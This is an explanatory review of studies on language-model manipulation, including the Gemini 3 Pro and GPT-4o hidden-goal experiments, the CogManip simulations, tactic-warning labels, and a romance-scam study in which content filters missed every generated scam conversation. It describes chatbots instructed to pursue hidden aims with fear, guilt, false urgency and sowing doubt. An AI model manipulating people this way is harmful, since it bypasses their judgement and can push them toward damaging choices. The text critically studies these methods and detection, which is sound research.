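*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered one question about public policy, money or health, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition, how to split an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements to choose. They rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and rated it again.

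The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups:

- Cards: participants read short arguments that favoured one side.
- Hidden goal: participants talked to the chatbot for at least five rounds. The researchers had told it to push for one side, but not to invent facts or deceive anyone.
- Hidden goal with tactics: the researchers also told the chatbot to use manipulative tactics.

The team tracked eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency, false promises, pressure to conform, maligning other groups, making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them.

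The table shows the percentage of people who changed sides, among those who began on the opposite side from the cards or chatbot. The percentages come from the published counts.

| Subject | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Money | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Health | 46 | 41 | 55 |

The chatbot clearly beat the cards on policy and money, but on health it did so only when instructed to use the tactics. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have made it less engaging on health, and participants did find it more repetitive on that topic. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users.

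Actions changed less than beliefs. After the policy conversations, about 40% of people in each chatbot group agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of card readers, but chatbot users weren't significantly more likely to donate part of their bonus. In the investment task, about 61% of chatbot users risked a bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of card readers.

Some of this influence was probably ordinary persuasion. No group talked to a chatbot that was open about its goal, so the researchers can't separate the effect of hiding the goal from the effect of a lively argument.

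### More tactics, much the same effect

A language model judged how often the chatbot used the eight tactics in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the share of people who changed sides was nearly the same in the two chatbot groups, and none of the policy outcomes differed significantly between them.

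The tactics seemed to matter more for the other topics. Instructions to use them helped the chatbot strengthen people's existing preferences about investments and change their preferences about supplements. But the team counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown how much the instructions increased their use on the other topics.

Individual tactics also had mixed results. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and actions, while maligning others and sowing doubt about people and institutions were associated with more change in beliefs. The team corrected these correlations after the paper's first version because of a data-filtering error, and didn't adjust for the number of combinations tested. A chatbot may also appeal to guilt when someone is already refusing, in which case the appeal wouldn't be the cause of the failure.

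The language model that counted the tactics is another weak point. It was right on 95% of clear examples but only 57% of difficult ones. On a small sample of difficult replies, experts agreed with it only slightly more than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15). The experts agreed with ordinary people even less (−0.05). Such errors could hide a real connection between tactics and effect. The comparison between the two chatbot groups is safer because it depends on the chatbot's instructions rather than the count.

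*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment with a similar result, in which 233 people discussed decisions with AI agents. Agents with a hidden aim moved people towards harmful options, and giving these agents a set of established manipulation strategies did not increase the harm.

### More tactics in generated conversations

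Akbulut and colleagues also generated policy conversations in which a language model played the participant. The chatbot used at least one tactic in 64.5% of its replies when it was instructed to use them and in 22.3% when it wasn't. Both rates were more than twice those with real people. Fear, guilt and maligning others were the most common tactics in both sets of conversations.

The team thinks the rates differed because real and simulated participants behave differently. But the team could also give the chatbot more aggressive instructions when no real person was involved, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, using the generated conversations to estimate how often a chatbot manipulates real people would probably give far too high a figure.

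### Everyday advice and hidden incentives

For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen and colleagues recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK. Participants chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds. Before and after the conversation, they rated a related belief from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

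Four of the six groups talked to a chatbot with a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The incentive was either harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, or meant to do good. The other two groups talked to an ordinary assistant. In half the groups, the chatbot tailored its replies to the participant's personal profile.

A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone would move towards the harmful belief. This is better evidence of influence than the average change in ratings of 15.7 points, which isn't the effect of manipulation because it counts movement in either direction and includes the people who had an ordinary assistant.

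Shen and colleagues then used GPT-4o to run prompts from earlier detection research on the conversations. Its answers to the prompts from MentalManip and CLAIM, the courtroom system, had almost no correlation with how much beliefs changed (−0.02 and 0.04). A general rating of persuasiveness had the highest correlation, at 0.14.

This test was rather harsh, because a manipulation detector shouldn't flag a conversation in which honest advice changed someone's mind. The team also didn't test detectors trained on film dialogue. A fairer test would use only the conversations with a harmful incentive and check whether the ones a detector flagged had moved people further towards the harmful belief than the others.

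The team also asked four models, all from 2025 or earlier, to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, much higher than the correlations for the detection prompts. Some of this correlation may come from the initial rating alone, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up.

The predictions were also less accurate than the correlations suggest. GPT-4o did best, with an average error of 14.3 points. Always predicting no change would give an average error of 15.7 points, equal to the average change, and would be slightly more accurate than two of the four models. GPT-4o tended to predict too little change, while Gemini and Llama predicted too much. Adding people's personal profiles made little consistent difference.

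### Whether it is manipulation, and whether it is wrong

Shen and colleagues treat identifying manipulation and judging it morally as separate steps. To identify it, they ask how well the influence is hidden, whether it exploits a weakness, and whether it targets a particular person, though a case doesn't need all three. To judge it, they ask whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the person is, how much power the influencer has, and whether the person can undo the result.

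A chatbot might steer a lonely user towards joining a walking group by hiding its aim and playing on her loneliness. Shen and colleagues could identify this as manipulation because of those methods and still judge it fairly harmless. They would judge it much more harshly if the chatbot used the same methods to keep her talking to it. Under a definition that requires a benefit to the manipulator, only the second case would clearly count as manipulation.

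Most labels on fiction combine two judgements, whether an act puts pressure on someone and whether it is wrong. Asking labellers each question separately about Noah's threat to Allie on the Ferris wheel in *The Notebook* would show which they were judging.

### Simulated victims

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) also measured influence, but on simulated people. They had 13 language models act as assistants in 1,000 invented situations on subjects such as shopping, career plans and emotional support. In each four-round conversation, the assistant had a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant targeted one of those weaknesses.

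GPT-4o also acted as the judge. It scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, including fabrication, flattery, false urgency and emotional blackmail, and separately scored how well the user resisted. The judge could read the assistant's private reasoning, which no victim could see, and was instructed not to give a zero lightly.

Total manipulation and resistance had a correlation of −0.89. This is weaker evidence that manipulation works than it appears, because the same judge gave both scores and the simulated user had been told to waver. The correlation also comes from 65 averages, one for each model in each type of situation, which hides most of the variation between conversations.

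To check the judge, 14 people scored 1,680 of the conversations. Some of them gave totals anywhere from 0 to 120, while most of the judge's totals were between 20 and 40. After Yue and colleagues adjusted for these differences in scoring, the correlation between the human scores and the judge's was 0.46. This is moderate agreement about how manipulative the assistants were, but it doesn't show that a real person would have given in.

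The simulation in *CogManip* may even misrepresent which tactics work. Emotional blackmail, which includes amplifying fear, had the strongest association with weak resistance from its simulated victims. Among Akbulut and colleagues' real participants, however, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. The studies differ too much to contradict each other directly, but GPT-4o may have played its victims like victims in stories.

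### Warnings that name the tactic

Labels can be useful even if they don't predict influence. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. About half of them saw a warning after the third reply. From then on, they saw labels on manipulative replies and could open an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim. On average, people moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief without these warnings and 3.3 points with them.

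Some of the 15.3 points may be a statistical artefact. The researchers offered people topics on which they had given low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate again. But this applies to both groups, so it doesn't explain the 12-point difference.

It is less clear which part of the warning helped. Revealing the hidden aim may have mattered more than naming the tactic. Nobody received the warnings while talking to an honest chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much good advice people would reject after a false alarm.

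The labels were also unusually reliable because they came from the chatbot's own plan, whereas a bank or messaging service would have only the text. When Smith and colleagues labelled 100 replies from the text alone, two researchers agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.35 to 0.49), and a language model hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11).

### Influence that looks like kindness

A detector could match human labellers perfectly and still miss the manipulation that succeeds in influencing people. Labellers reached moderate agreement on film dialogue, but closer agreement wouldn't solve this problem.

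Romance scams show how this could happen. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had 22 people exchange messages for a week with a person and a language model, believing both were human. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, with plenty of attention and emotional support. One participant remembered the model as "a very good listener", a quality people are unlikely to see as a warning sign. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The sample is tiny and the two partners recommended different apps, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

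Gressel and colleagues also generated 250 romance-scam conversations that ended before any request for money, and ran three companies' content filters on them. The filters did not correctly flag any of the conversations. They screen mainly for abuse and explicit crimes. A dedicated scam detector should do better, although each message, like Mark's, looks kind on its own.

### Attempts that fail

Influence can't be the only standard either, because a failed attempt at manipulation is still manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues call the wrong of bypassing someone's judgement "process harm", and the damage that may follow "outcome harm". The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

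Labels based only on influence would also depend on the recipient, so the same message could be labelled manipulative or harmless depending on how trusting that person was. If Irving's honest accounts persuaded Tonya to lend him the money, he would look like a manipulator because her beliefs had changed so much. A bank has reason to flag failed attempts too, because the same fraudster will probably call someone else. It would be better for a dataset to record the tactic, the speaker's aim and the effect separately.

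### Consent, stakes and time

Researchers can't measure the most serious manipulation because they mustn't cause serious harm. People consent to the experiments without knowing their full purpose, and learn about the deception afterwards. In most of these experiments, participants know they are talking to an AI system. Gressel and colleagues needed an ethics board's permission to hide this, and they monitored the conversations for signs of distress.

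The stakes are low too. Participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study risked a few dollars at most, and few people have strong feelings about a supplement they have just heard of. They may have changed their minds more easily than they would about their savings or their marriage. In the policy task, they couldn't leave the browser window to check what the chatbot had told them. Outside an experiment, people can usually look things up or ask a friend, unless the manipulator has isolated them.

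Most of the conversations lasted only five to ten rounds, and participants gave their final ratings immediately afterwards, so we don't know whether the changes lasted. Even Gressel and colleagues' experiment took only a week, and they asked participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Real romance scams can take months, and the target can stop replying at any time. An experiment on coercive control would be harder, because no ethics board would let researchers treat anyone as Mark treated Leila.
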